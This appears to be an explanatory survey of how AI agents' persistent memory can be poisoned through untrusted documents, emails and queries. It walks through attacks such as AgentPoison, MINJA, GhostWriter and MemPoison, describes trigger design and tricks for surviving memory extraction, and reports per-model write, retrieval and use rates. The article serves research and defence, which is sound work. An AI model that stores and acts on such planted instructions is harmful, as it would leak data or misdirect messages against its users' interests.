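# How AI agents learn from untrusted feedback, signals and memories, and how that learning can be steered

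## How can what an agent meets today change what it does tomorrow?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. While a chatbot answers questions about flights, an agent can compare prices, book a flight and add it to a calendar. Many agents also carry something over from one job to the next. Some keep notes about the people they work for, some write instructions for later jobs based on finished ones, and some run on models that developers retrain on users' reactions. Each of these lets people and material outside the agent change what it does later.

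A session is one continuous task or conversation, after which the software clears the model's working text. Persistent memory is information saved outside the model and available in later sessions. A feedback signal is a rating, user reaction or measured outcome used to judge and change an agent's behaviour. Untrusted input is any content or signal that someone other than the agent's user or operator (whoever runs the agent) can shape, such as a web page, an email from a stranger or a shared document. Most untrusted input is harmless; the term only describes who could have shaped it. Whether a signal is trusted can also depend on where it is used. A user's thumbs-up is trusted input to that user's own notes, but if a developer trains a shared model on it, it becomes untrusted input for every other user because it comes from a stranger.

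### Three places where an input can have an effect

A language model computes each reply from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount of text. During a session, the window contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, any pages and emails the agent has fetched, and the agent's own earlier steps. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls whatever fits in the window the agent's working memory. An input that is stored only in the window stops influencing the agent when the session ends, so a user who notices something odd can close the session and start again, although this does not recall an email that the agent has already sent.

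Persistent memory outlives the session and is often simple. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a tool with which Claude stores what it learns in ordinary files and reads them back in later conversations. The application's developer controls the storage. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change over time.

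Users and operators can undo an entry in persistent memory if they can find it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it, and that the memory summary users can see may be incomplete. To remove information fully, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any copies in files or connected apps such as Gmail. Developers sometimes have better tools than users. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, and a way to roll back to an earlier version.

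The model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns one text into another. An agent doesn't change them by reading something. An input affects the weights only when a developer trains on it, for instance by collecting conversations and ratings and adjusting the model towards the answers people liked. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on, so what a mass-market product remembers about a user can affect the weights. OpenAI excludes business accounts by default.

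A change to the weights affects everyone who uses the model and lasts until the developer retrains or replaces it. Users cannot reverse the change and usually cannot see it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts memory kept as text, which people can read and edit, with memory in the weights, where each update requires costly retraining and may cause the model to lose older knowledge. Some developers put new material into a small add-on set of weights, which they can later detach without changing the main model.

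### What agents remember

The damage a bad entry in persistent memory can do depends partly on the type of content it holds. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides persistent memory into factual, experience and procedural memory. Factual memory covers knowledge about the user or the surroundings, such as preferences and company policies. Experience memory records what the agent tried before and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable step-by-step instructions that the agent loads when a matching task comes up.

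To adapt an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, an agent that handles returns for a shop would have all of these kinds of memory. The rule that customers have 30 days to return shoes is factual memory. The record of last Tuesday's dispute over a worn pair is experience memory. The script for processing a return (check the order, check the date, issue the label, refund the card) is procedural memory.

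The script governs action most directly because it already states what to do next. A fact has to pass through the model's reasoning about the case, where it may prove irrelevant or be outweighed by something else in the context window. A past experience has to resemble the present case closely enough to be worth copying. If somebody slips a wrong return period into factual memory, the error matters only for customers near the deadline, but if an unnecessary step gets into the script, the agent may carry it out on every return. Dash and colleagues therefore rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target.

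Agents increasingly write such procedures themselves. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lists systems that keep successful runs as examples, build libraries of executable skills, or condense experience into guidelines and workflows. The kinds of memory can overlap. For example, "The user always wants a copy sent to accounting" looks like a fact about a person but works as an instruction.

### The loop

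Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, give a compact description of how memory and behaviour feed each other. Let Mₜ stand for the contents of memory after session t, with M₀ empty. Let xₜ be the user's request in session t, and sₜ the complete record of that session: the request, the agent's actions, everything its tools returned, and its final answer. Before the session, the software retrieves

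cₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

which means that a retrieval procedure R searches the memory left by earlier sessions for entries that bear on the new request. The software places the result, cₜ, in a fresh context window together with the request, and the agent acts on both. Afterwards comes the write:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

An update procedure U takes the old memory and the record of the session and produces the new memory. U can be as simple as appending a line to a file, or it can extract facts, merge duplicates and link related notes. A direct instruction, a standing policy, a routine summary or a finished task may trigger it. It can also run some time after the session. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports on a background job at Anthropic that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions and builds a reorganised memory from them, leaving the original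 intact.

The two formulas form a loop because sₜ depends on cₜ. What the agent retrieves affects its actions, and those actions become input to the next write.

Suppose a traveller asks her assistant in March for a flight to Lisbon and mentions wanting an aisle seat. The record s₁ contains her request, the search results, the pages the assistant opened and the booking. U condenses this record into one line, "prefers aisle seats", which becomes part of M₁. In May she asks for a flight to Oslo and says nothing about seating. R finds the line, the software puts it next to her request, and the assistant books an aisle seat.

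If the owner of one of the pages the assistant opened in March had added a sentence saying that this traveller likes to book through a particular website, that sentence would have entered s₁ with everything else the tools returned. If U condensed it too, M₁ would contain two lines in the same format, one from the traveller and one from the page's owner. In May, R might return both, and the assistant might well book through the website the owner named. Every part of the loop would have worked as it did before, but the loop lacks provenance, a record of where a stored entry came from and what it was derived from. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems.

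The stranger profits only if the system writes the planted entry to memory, a later session retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden in Memory*). The write rate is the share of attempts in which the entry is stored. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions (in some studies, of stored entries) in which the planted content comes back into the working text. The use rate is the share of retrievals in which the agent acts on the content, and the end-to-end rate is the share of attempts that pass all three stages. A high rate at one stage is therefore weak evidence that attempts usually succeed. If half of the attempts reaching each stage passed it, only one in eight would succeed overall.

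### Prompt injection, with and without memory

The stranger's sentence is a case of prompt injection, in which material an agent reads contains hidden instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. This works because language models don't keep commands and data in separate channels, as ordinary software mostly does. Dash and colleagues explain that a model processes everything as one flat sequence, with no structural mark to separate an instruction from a passage on a web page. Developers train models to give precedence to users and operators, but this learned tendency can fail. When text from several sources shares a context window, the model also cannot reliably determine which part came from where.

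If an agent has no persistent memory, the damage from an attack stays within the session. The attacker has to get hostile text in front of the agent while it can do what the attacker wants, and has to do this again for each further success. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes this as having to "win" in a single prompt.

An agent with memory can keep acting on a false instruction long after it has left the context window. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that falls for it may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or harmful content that affects later sessions. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker only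 needs to control one document that the assistant reads. The attacker has no access to the memory store and neither sees nor takes part in the later conversations. Memory poisoning is also harder to detect. Microsoft points out that users are paying less attention by the time the entry takes effect and that investigators have a harder time reconstructing what happened.

A planted memory is more convenient for the attacker, but it can fail in more ways than ordinary prompt injection, which needs the model to comply only once, on the spot. The memory has to survive whatever condensing and rewriting U performs, then compete with every other entry for a place in cₜ, and then still seem relevant to a request that the attacker could only guess at. How often this works has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between memory systems.

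### Going wrong without an attacker

Stored memories can mislead an agent even if no attacker planted them. For example, the traveller may have wanted an aisle seat in March because she had hurt her knee. By autumn her knee has healed and she prefers a window seat, but the agent's note still records a preference for the aisle. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that poorly governed memory accumulates stale assumptions and misleading procedural habits. *AdMem* (2026) notes that information carried over from other tasks can hurt performance when it confuses the agent more than it helps.

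Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, offer a clean way to define the harm. Score a task 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, once with the retrieved memory and once without any, and subtract the second score from the first. The result is 1 if the memory rescued the task, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it spoiled a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. In live use nobody runs each task twice, so a system has to fall back on feedback signals. Their own system, Leto, gives every memory an initial usefulness forecast u₀ between 0 and 1. It then counts a user's confirmation as 1 and a correction as 0, and computes

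u = (k·u₀ + sum of the observations) / (k + n)

where n is the number of observations and k sets how much the forecast weighs against them. With a forecast of 0.5, a weight of 2 and three confirmations, the score climbs to 0.8, and when space is short Leto favours memories with higher scores.

But a confirmation is a loose proxy for what a memory contributed. The traveller who writes "perfect, thanks" may be thanking the assistant for the low fare while putting up with the seat, and the seating note could still get the credit. Chen and Paracha acknowledge that their signals do not directly measure an individual memory's contribution. When developers retrain a model on users' reactions, the same gap between what people signal and what serves them can occur on a far larger scale.

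Deliberate steering and honest error act through the same U and R, but they call for different defences. A filter that looks for hostile instructions will miss a note that was accurate when written but is now out of date, such as one about a knee injury that has since healed. An attacker can also study the filter and reword the instructions to get past it.

### Why designers accept the risk

Designers build memory into agents because agents without it start from nothing every time. *Leto* includes a comparison on *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of linked tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. An agent with no memory succeeded in 10.63 per cent of cases and one with Leto in 18.33 per cent, and the gap grew further along the chain of tasks. Chen and Paracha were testing their own product. Plain search over the raw history reached 16.21 per cent, so most of the gain seems to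 come from having any access to the past. Success rates were low even with memory, and *MemoryArena* also reports low rates for the memory methods it tested.

Stored procedures can also save effort. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated world reused scripts from an earlier task and needed 30, 7 and 26 per cent fewer steps on three new tasks, averaged over five runs each. Companies report much larger benefits. According to Anthropic, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with cutting first-pass errors by 97 per cent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in the legal software firm Harvey's own tests. Both figures come from customers and appear on a vendor's product pages, so they warrant caution.

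Lessons from past work do not always help. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested agents with and without such lessons on customer-service tasks. The lessons added 2.0 percentage points for a retailer and 1.5 for an airline, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. A verified record of the current task's state, which needs no memory of earlier tasks, added 23.9 points. According to *AdMem*, long-term memory mainly helps in work where similar situations recur.

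Memory makes the most striking difference in personalisation. On PrefEval, which tests whether an agent honours a preference the user stated earlier, Chen and Paracha measured 1.4 per cent without memory and 60.5 per cent with Leto. An agent with the entire conversation in its context window, including the preference, scored only 3.3 per cent. Leto did better by restating the preference in a short profile at the start of every request. A brief statement about the user, repeated in each request, evidently influences a model far more than the same information in a long transcript, and presumably does so whether the user or a stranger supplied it.

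## How does text from outside become a memory the agent trusts?

The traveller's assistant had one update procedure, which condensed each finished session into a few lines. Real agents write to memory at several moments and for different reasons. Dash and colleagues sort these writes into four channels, according to what triggers the write and what decides its content. Only one channel is direct, meaning that an instruction dictates the content. In the other three, which are inferred, the model works out what to keep.

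### The four write channels

The direct channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. When the traveller tells her assistant to remember that she is a vegetarian, it saves exactly that. Her instruction triggers the save and supplies the content, and the model doesn't check whether the statement belongs in memory. But a web page can contain the same kind of instruction, and the model may follow it as if she had typed it.

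A standing rule about memory leads an agent to save things that nobody asked it to save. Operators often include such a rule, for example to save anything relevant, in the system prompt, which holds the agent's general instructions and which the software places at the start of every context window. Any incoming text can then trigger a save, because the model judges what to store under the rule. While booking a hotel, the agent might read that the reception desk closes at ten and save that to memory.

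When an agent's context window fills up or a session ends, the software automatically has the model write a summary, a process called compaction. The content depends on the prompt that asks for the summary and on what the model picks out as important, so a remark by the user and a remark on a web page can end up in the same paragraph.

The remaining channel turns a finished task into a skill, a stored procedure like the one the shop's returns agent follows. The agent considers saving a skill after it meets an unfamiliar workflow, recovers from an error, is corrected by the user or finishes a task successfully. It decides whether the work would make a reusable procedure and, if so, writes down the steps. After dealing with a parcel that came back without a label, for example, it may save everything it did, including a step it took only because it was following an instruction in a document.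 If the shop's manager had asked it to save the steps, the write would count as an explicit instruction, because a channel is defined by who starts and controls the write.

An attacker has to prepare differently for each channel. To use an explicit instruction, the attacker only needs to know that the agent follows requests in ordinary language. To exploit a standing policy, the attacker, who hasn't seen the policy, has to write something that looks worth saving. A long document can help fill the context window and trigger compaction while the attacker's text is still in it. To exploit skills, the attacker only needs to know that the agent creates them. Dash and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker controls only some of the material the agent reads, cannot read or edit the memory, cannot write as the user and does not know which model is running.

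### Weaknesses in the model, the prompt and the architecture

Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, and both also contribute to ordinary prompt injection. The model separates instructions from data only weakly, which makes the explicit channel exploitable, and it fails to track sources, which affects standing policies and compaction. Losing track of a source may do little harm in a single reply, because the user can still look at the web page. But a stored line usually contains the claim without the page around it, so a later session has even less information for judging the claim than the session that wrote it.

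The prompts that designers write have two more weaknesses. First, their rules about what to save tend to be vague. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, used wording along the lines of saving relevant or important information. A false notice about how employees should log in would be relevant and important if it were true, so the rule gives no reason to leave it out. Second, prompts for compaction typically don't tell the model to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently, so the model keeps whatever seems important, wherever it came from.

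The other five concern the architecture, meaning the software around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and its arrival in the store.
- Text from users, tools, documents and earlier memories goes into one shared context window.
- Outside material can influence when compaction happens, because it uses up space in the window.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
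- An agent that refines its own skills may build later versions around a planted step.

These nine faults are related. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that the missing check on skills is a special case of the missing check on memory in general, but they list it separately because a skill directly controls what the agent does. The model's trouble with sources would also matter much less if the software kept those sources apart. The layers are still useful for deciding who could repair what. An operator can rewrite a vague rule in an afternoon and, with more effort, add a check in front of the memory store, but can't do much about how a model reads text.

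### Commands, facts and precedents

The study groups attacks into six classes. In the simplest, explicit command insertion, a document or web page contains an instruction to remember something. In conditional command insertion, the instruction takes effect only if the user gives a common reply, such as saying yes when the agent asks about something else. In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim in several places, which leads the model to treat it as important when it writes the summary.

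Dash and colleagues call these strong-signal attacks, because the raw text contains a pattern that a filter could in principle recognise, such as a command to save something. The label fits repetition less well, because some of their test cases repeat the claim in different words throughout a document, so that no single sentence looks odd.

Weak-signal attacks contain no command. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a falsehood as ordinary knowledge, such as a claim in a network guide that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain address. The agent stores the claim because it looks like the kind of information the memory policy is meant to save. False precedent insertion uses an invented record of a past job, with the task, the steps and the successful result. One of the steps serves the attacker, and an agent that stores the record as experience may repeat that step. In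 skill-procedure insertion, the attacker sets up a task that already includes a harmful step and that the agent will turn into a skill.

A careful reader could find nothing wrong with a weak-signal text. The guide doesn't contain the facts about the company needed to tell whether the password address is genuine. The prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tried missed most weak-signal text.

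### What MPBench measured

To compare the classes, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, with 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other classes. Each case gives an agent a routine task, such as handling an email or running a script, and places the attacker's text in the task material. After the session, another language model reads the memory store and judges whether any entry contains the attacker's directive, verbatim or paraphrased. If so, the case counts as a successful write. A new session then opens with a request on a related subject, and the test checks whether the agent's answer or actions follow the planted entry.

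The agents were OpenClaw and HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research that writes its own skills. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with their default prompts and memory settings. On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34.25 per cent of cases and HERMES in 66.67 per cent. When the content was stored, it influenced the later session in 17.40 per cent of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70 per cent on HERMES.

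| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: written | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fabricated fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
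| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Planted skill step | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The test measures only the outcome, so the later effect covers retrieval and use together. Multiplying this effect by the write rate within each class, then averaging over the classes, gives an end-to-end rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, but HERMES was roughly eight times as easy to steer.

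Part of the gap comes from HERMES's more permissive rule about what to save and its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, about a page of text, which an attacker's document easily reaches. The difference is greatest for fabricated facts, which an agent stores only if it judges them worth keeping. OpenClaw stored 8.33 per cent of them and HERMES 64.50 per cent.

The agents also differ in how they load memories. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the model sees a planted entry whatever the user asks. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool, so a planted entry has no effect unless the agent searches for it. Because HERMES needs no search, its later effect for facts and precedents roughly measures how often the agent acts on a false entry already in its prompt. The figures of 42.12 and 35.45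 per cent suggest that it often didn't. For OpenClaw, the published figures don't show whether the agent failed to search or found the entry and ignored it.

Strong-signal attacks did better on OpenClaw on average, but it stored the plainest command less often than a false precedent. It stored the conditional command by far the most often. Perhaps the user's real "yes" made storing it look authorised, though the study did not test this.

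Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. The mechanism is convincing, but they compared two agents that differ in more than their memory settings. A cleaner test would change only the write rule, or only the way memories are loaded, in a single agent. The study also used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the attacker's text in a labelled block next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted external data. A real web page arrives through a tool without such a warning, so the label may have lowered the write rates. On the other hand, the agent was certain to receive the text, and the follow-up request was written to match the planted subject, which might not come up for months in ordinary use.

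### How much access does an attacker need?

Early work on memory poisoning assumed the attacker had much more access than MPBench does. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) introduced AgentPoison, in which the attacker inserts a few entries directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. They justified this assumption by noting that some agents rely on outside retrieval services or on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

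AgentPoison exploits the way most agents search their memory. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, like coordinates in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. The software converts each new request the same way and retrieves the nearest entries. AgentPoison searches for a trigger, a short phrase that moves any request containing it into a region with few ordinary texts. The planted entries are in the same region, so the agent retrieves them when a request contains the trigger and almost never otherwise. The tampering is hard to notice because the agent works normally on other requests.

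Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. The agents retrieved the poisoned records in 82 per cent of cases, and 63 per cent of cases ended in the intended harmful effect. The success rate above 80 per cent in the paper's abstract corresponds to the retrieval figure. The attack poisoned less than 0.1 per cent of the store and reduced accuracy on ordinary requests by less than one percentage point. But the attacker needed to write to the store, get the trigger into a later request, and have full access to the store's embedding model while designing the trigger, although triggers also worked on other embedding models.

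The following year, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) described MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries. Suppose a hospital's staff share an agent that answers questions from patient records and keeps past questions, with its reasoning, as examples. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false remark that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent reasons accordingly and stores the exchange. In further queries, the attacker gradually shortens the remark, while the stored examples keep the agent reasoning in the same way. Eventually the memory holds a normal-looking question about A, answered with B's data. The agent may retrieve this example when a doctor later asks about A.

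Across shopping, medical and general-knowledge tasks, MINJA got its records stored in 98.2 per cent of attempts and produced the wrong reasoning for 76.8 per cent of the victims' queries. These results depend on all users sharing one memory bank. Dong and colleagues say such sharing is common, and that where each user has a separate memory, an attacker could still hijack an account. But an attacker who has someone's account can do plenty of damage without poisoning its memory.

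The success rate also depends on what else is in memory. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 in one set of medical records, success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, although it stayed above 80 per cent on another medical dataset and in the shopping task. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a steeper fall when they started the agent with six legitimate memories, two of them about the patient under attack. Success dropped from 62 to 6.67 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94 per cent to zero with Llama-3.1-8B.

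In the Llama runs, the write rate stayed near 100 per cent while the harm disappeared. Sunil and colleagues think that correct examples outnumbered the planted ones among the retrieved entries and that the model copied the majority. Their study is small, with one pair of patients and one question. It also used a crude search that ranks entries by how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other, which favours past questions that name only the patient under attack. Still, the study shows that testing an attack on an empty memory can make it look much more effective than it would be against a memory that already holds correct examples.

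In later attacks, the attacker doesn't have to be a user. One document was enough in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, in which the attacker emails someone whose agent monitors the inbox. The email doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a command. In one example, it claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the change, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

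Across five agents and four models, GhostWriter's content entered memory in about 98 per cent of attempts and affected behaviour in about 60 per cent. The write rate is far higher than any in MPBench, probably because an attacker has little to overcome when an agent stores everything it receives. Torres and colleagues note that agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction, and their setup automatically passes each email into the memory system.

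Torres and colleagues consider the assumptions behind older attacks impractical. They say AgentPoison needs access to the memory store and MINJA needs the victim's credentials. The objection to MINJA holds for a personal assistant but not for the shared memory it was designed for, where an attacker can use any account. They also criticise Zombie Agents, an attack through web pages, because it worked only if the agent stored the same content hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

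Attackers with less access also have more reason to keep their text inconspicuous. *MemIncept* describes how hard it is to write a memory entry that is effective without being visibly malicious. It therefore uses a set of queries that look benign and steer the agent only in combination. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) takes a similar approach with EvoBreak, which spreads an attack across several tasks and experiences that each look harmless on their own. Any check that judges entries one at a time would have trouble detecting such attacks.

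### Getting past a selective memory

Many current systems change the text they receive before storing it. In Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem, three widely used designs, a language model extracts what seems worth keeping and rewrites it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested older attacks against these systems, adapting AgentPoison so that its content arrived through conversation. They gave each test agent 2,000 ordinary memories beforehand. Against a personal assistant that stored text verbatim, AgentPoison succeeded in 72 per cent of test requests and MINJA in 45 per cent. With Mem0, the success rates were 2 and 3 per cent respectively.

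Selective storage breaks AgentPoison. The trigger has no meaningful connection to the harmful content, so the extractor may discard it as noise. If the extractor keeps the trigger, it may save the trigger and the harmful content as separate facts, and a later request then retrieves only the trigger. The rewriting step can also reword the trigger so that it no longer matches the request. Selective storage also weakens MINJA, because the extractor shortens or splits the chain of reasoning that the attack depends on.

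The new attack, also called MemPoison, addresses each of these failures. It joins the trigger and the harmful content in a statement where each depends on the other, so the extractor treats them as one fact. It uses a trigger that resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to keep names unchanged when they rephrase text. Much like AgentPoison, it also tunes the trigger so texts containing it lie close together and far from ordinary memories.

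MemPoison succeeded in 77 to 95 per cent of requests that contained the trigger, across the three memory systems and three agents (personal, medical and financial). Wang and colleagues also removed its components one at a time on the personal assistant with Mem0, where the full attack succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. The attack never worked without the joining statement. It worked in 68 per cent of cases without the resemblance to a name, and in 54 per cent without the part of the tuning that pulls triggered texts together.

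Extraction had stopped the older attacks largely by accident. It is meant to save space and keep memories useful, and it tends to keep coherent facts and exact names. That is sensible for honest text, but an attacker who knows what extraction keeps can write text to match. A designer therefore can't count selective storage as a security check just because it stopped attacks that weren't designed to get through it.

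Like AgentPoison, MemPoison needs the trigger to appear in a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a document the user asks about, or choose a phrase the user is likely to type. In their experiments, they planted the content through conversation, which suits a shared workplace assistant better than a private one. For private memories, they propose planting it through web pages or emails, and cite other researchers' work on that approach. The attack may also be less effective against systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, which they did not test.

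They then tried MemPoison on HERMES itself with different models, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5 stored every attempt, and every one took effect. GPT-5.4 stored 83 per cent, and 71 per cent took effect. Claude Opus 4.6 stored 20 per cent, and 12 per cent took effect.

Yet the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time when a separate memory system handled storage and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from the retrieved memories. Wang and colleagues infer that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to remember than when it answers from memory. This inference is tentative because it rests on one attack with one kind of content. But if changing the model can move HERMES's write rate from 20 to 100 per cent, the 66.67 per cent in MPBench, measured with GPT-OSS-120B, is weak evidence of how HERMES would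 behave with another model.

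## How often does a planted memory change what the agent does later?

A reported 95 per cent success rate for an attack on an agent's memory may refer to writes, retrievals or harmful actions, and these rates can differ widely. In MPBench, OpenClaw stored about a third of the planted entries, but only about one attempt in twenty changed a later session.

The papers also use the same abbreviations for different stages. In MPBench, ASR (attack success rate) is the share of attempts that reach memory. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues use it for immediate obedience, where the agent carries out the instruction in the session in which it reads it, before memory is involved. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, uses it for the share of trials in which the agent performs the attacker's action in a test session. RSR refers to later behaviour in MPBench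 and to retrieval in MemoryDojo. Because the papers' ASR figures measure different things, this section uses write, retrieval, use and end-to-end rates throughout instead of the papers' own labels.

Even for the same stage, studies can use different denominators. Pulipaka and colleagues compute the retrieval rate only over entries that the agent stored, while Yang and colleagues compute it over all later sessions, including those in runs where the agent stored nothing. They also define a successful write differently. Pulipaka and colleagues require the stored entry to preserve the attacker's meaning, while Yang and colleagues also count entries that preserve only a fragment of it.

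### Multiplying the stages

Pulipaka and colleagues assembled 700 pairs, each containing an ordinary document (a court ruling, a piece of code, a news article) and something the attacker wants the assistant to remember. In 500 pairs, the planted memory concerns the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for a brand of cola. In the other 200, it is meant to change the assistant's actions, for instance by stating that the user wants a liability clause left out of all job offers. The attacker uses a single template, which an automated search had tuned on other models, and doesn't adapt it to the document.

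The study tested six models with two kinds of memory system. In one, the assistant decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In the other, a separate model, called the external memory manager, reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. To test the later stages, the researchers put planted memories in a store with harmless ones, opened a new session without the document, and checked whether the planted memory was retrieved and whether the agent acted on it. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the planted memory.

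The end-to-end rate is then the product of the three stages. For action goals, an external memory manager and related requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.031

or about 3 per cent, and DeepSeek V4-Pro gives

0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.627

or about 63 per cent. The same calculation for all six models, in per cent:

| Model | Write rate | Retrieval rate, related request | Use rate, related request | Product, related request | Product, unrelated request |
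|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 | 35 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 95 | 89 | 50 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 | 51 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5 | 95 | 80 | 63 | 1.4 |

Most of the difference between the models comes from the write stage, in how often they save a planted memory. DeepSeek stored fifteen times as many planted action goals as Claude, but was only a third more likely to act on one that it retrieved. When Claude controlled its own memory tool and saved nothing, it openly refused the planted request in 61 per cent of the action cases, while the other models mostly ignored the request without comment. Once a planted memory was in the store, Claude acted on it in 60 per cent of related tasks, so a user whose memory already held one would face a higher risk than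 Claude's low end-to-end rate suggests.

These products are approximations, because multiplying the rates is exact only if each is measured on the attempts that passed the stage before. Pulipaka and colleagues instead tested retrieval and use on the same 400 memories for every model, whether or not that model had stored them, because Claude had stored too few to test at the later stages. In an appendix, they measured each stage only on the attempts that passed the one before, for five models, excluding DeepSeek. They found end-to-end rates between 3.0 and 66.0 per cent for related action requests.

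Claude is again at 3 per cent, but this time it stored three of 100 memories, the manager retrieved all three, and Claude acted on all three. Three cases are too few to make that 100 per cent use rate reliable. GPT-5.5 rises from 35 to 65 per cent, probably because the chained figures start from write rates closer to those of models that save memories themselves. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 per cent of the action goals when it saved memories itself.

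For goals about tastes and beliefs, ranking models by write rate would have put two of them in the wrong order. In the chained test with related requests, GPT-5.4 stored 94 per cent of the planted memories and Claude stored 72 per cent. But fewer than half of the memories GPT-5.4 retrieved influenced its answers, compared with more than four fifths for Claude. The end-to-end rates were 41 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 52 per cent for Claude.

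Memories meant to leak private data were among the hardest to get stored. Once stored, though, all six models acted on them in 44 to 67 per cent of tests, more often than on memories with any other kind of action goal. Sending files is a large part of an office assistant's work, and Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that agents have trouble telling data leaks from normal work with tools.

They also tried the attack on live websites. It planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4), 24 of 25 on Claude (running Sonnet 4.6) and 22 of 25 on Kimi. All of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so 96 per cent is not an estimate of how often attacks on these products succeed in general. In the main test, Claude stored 64 per cent of the planted tastes and beliefs and 6.5 per cent of the action goals, even with direct control of its memory. The live test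 does show that laboratory successes carry over to real products, at least as far as storing the memory.

### When the next request is about something else

Planted memories are retrieved and used much less often when a request is unrelated to them. The memory manager retrieved planted action goals for 94 to 98 per cent of related requests but only 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. The use rate was 60 to 89 per cent for related requests and 6 to 17 per cent for unrelated ones. For unrelated requests, the product of the two rates was at most 1.4 per cent for any model, and the chained results ranged from 0 to 5 per cent.

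A planted memory works by passing for useful background. A note about clauses in job offers looks like a preference to respect when an agent is drafting a job offer, and the agent can follow it while appearing to do exactly what the user asked. The same note is irrelevant when the agent is compressing log files, so an attacker needs the user to return to the subject.

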